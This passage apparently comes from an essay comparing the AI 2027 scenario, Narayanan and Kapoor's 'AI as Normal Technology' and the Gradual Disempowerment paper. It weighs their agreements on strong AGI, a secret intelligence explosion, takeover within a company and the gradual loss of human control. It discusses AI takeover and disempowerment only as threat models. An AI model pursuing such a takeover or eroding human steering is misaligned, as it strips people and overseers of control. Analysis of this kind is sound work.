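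That criticism supports their distinction between technology and society, and it applies to *AI 2027* too. The scenario's largest admitted numerical error by 2026 was its forecast of how much the public would think about AI. A takeover inside a company depends less on forecasts about society than one that needs voters, firms and officials to behave in particular ways. Centring the story on AI research lets its writers rely mostly on predictions about technology, which they are better at.

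*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two groups agree on. Months earlier, three of its writers had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop and found none. Both groups accept that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work at least as well as the best people at almost everything. Until then, automating part of AI research speeds up the whole only moderately, because other bottlenecks remain. Both also accept that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal at all.

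*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how advanced AI could be built. *AI 2027* argues that a company could build it in a data centre by automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to develop through long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace. Both agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

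METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 counts against the claim that AI was nowhere near speeding up its own development. It conflicts less with the joint statement, because people still directed the research and a doubling could count as moderate. But the estimate rests mainly on benchmark scores, and Narayanan and Kapoor have always said that no one can tell from rising scores how fast hospitals, courts and ministries will change.

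*Gradual Disempowerment* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay both focus on AI's effects as it spreads through society, not on what happens in a company's data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives people repeated chances to steer the technology, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that each step of adoption also removes some of people's power to steer it.
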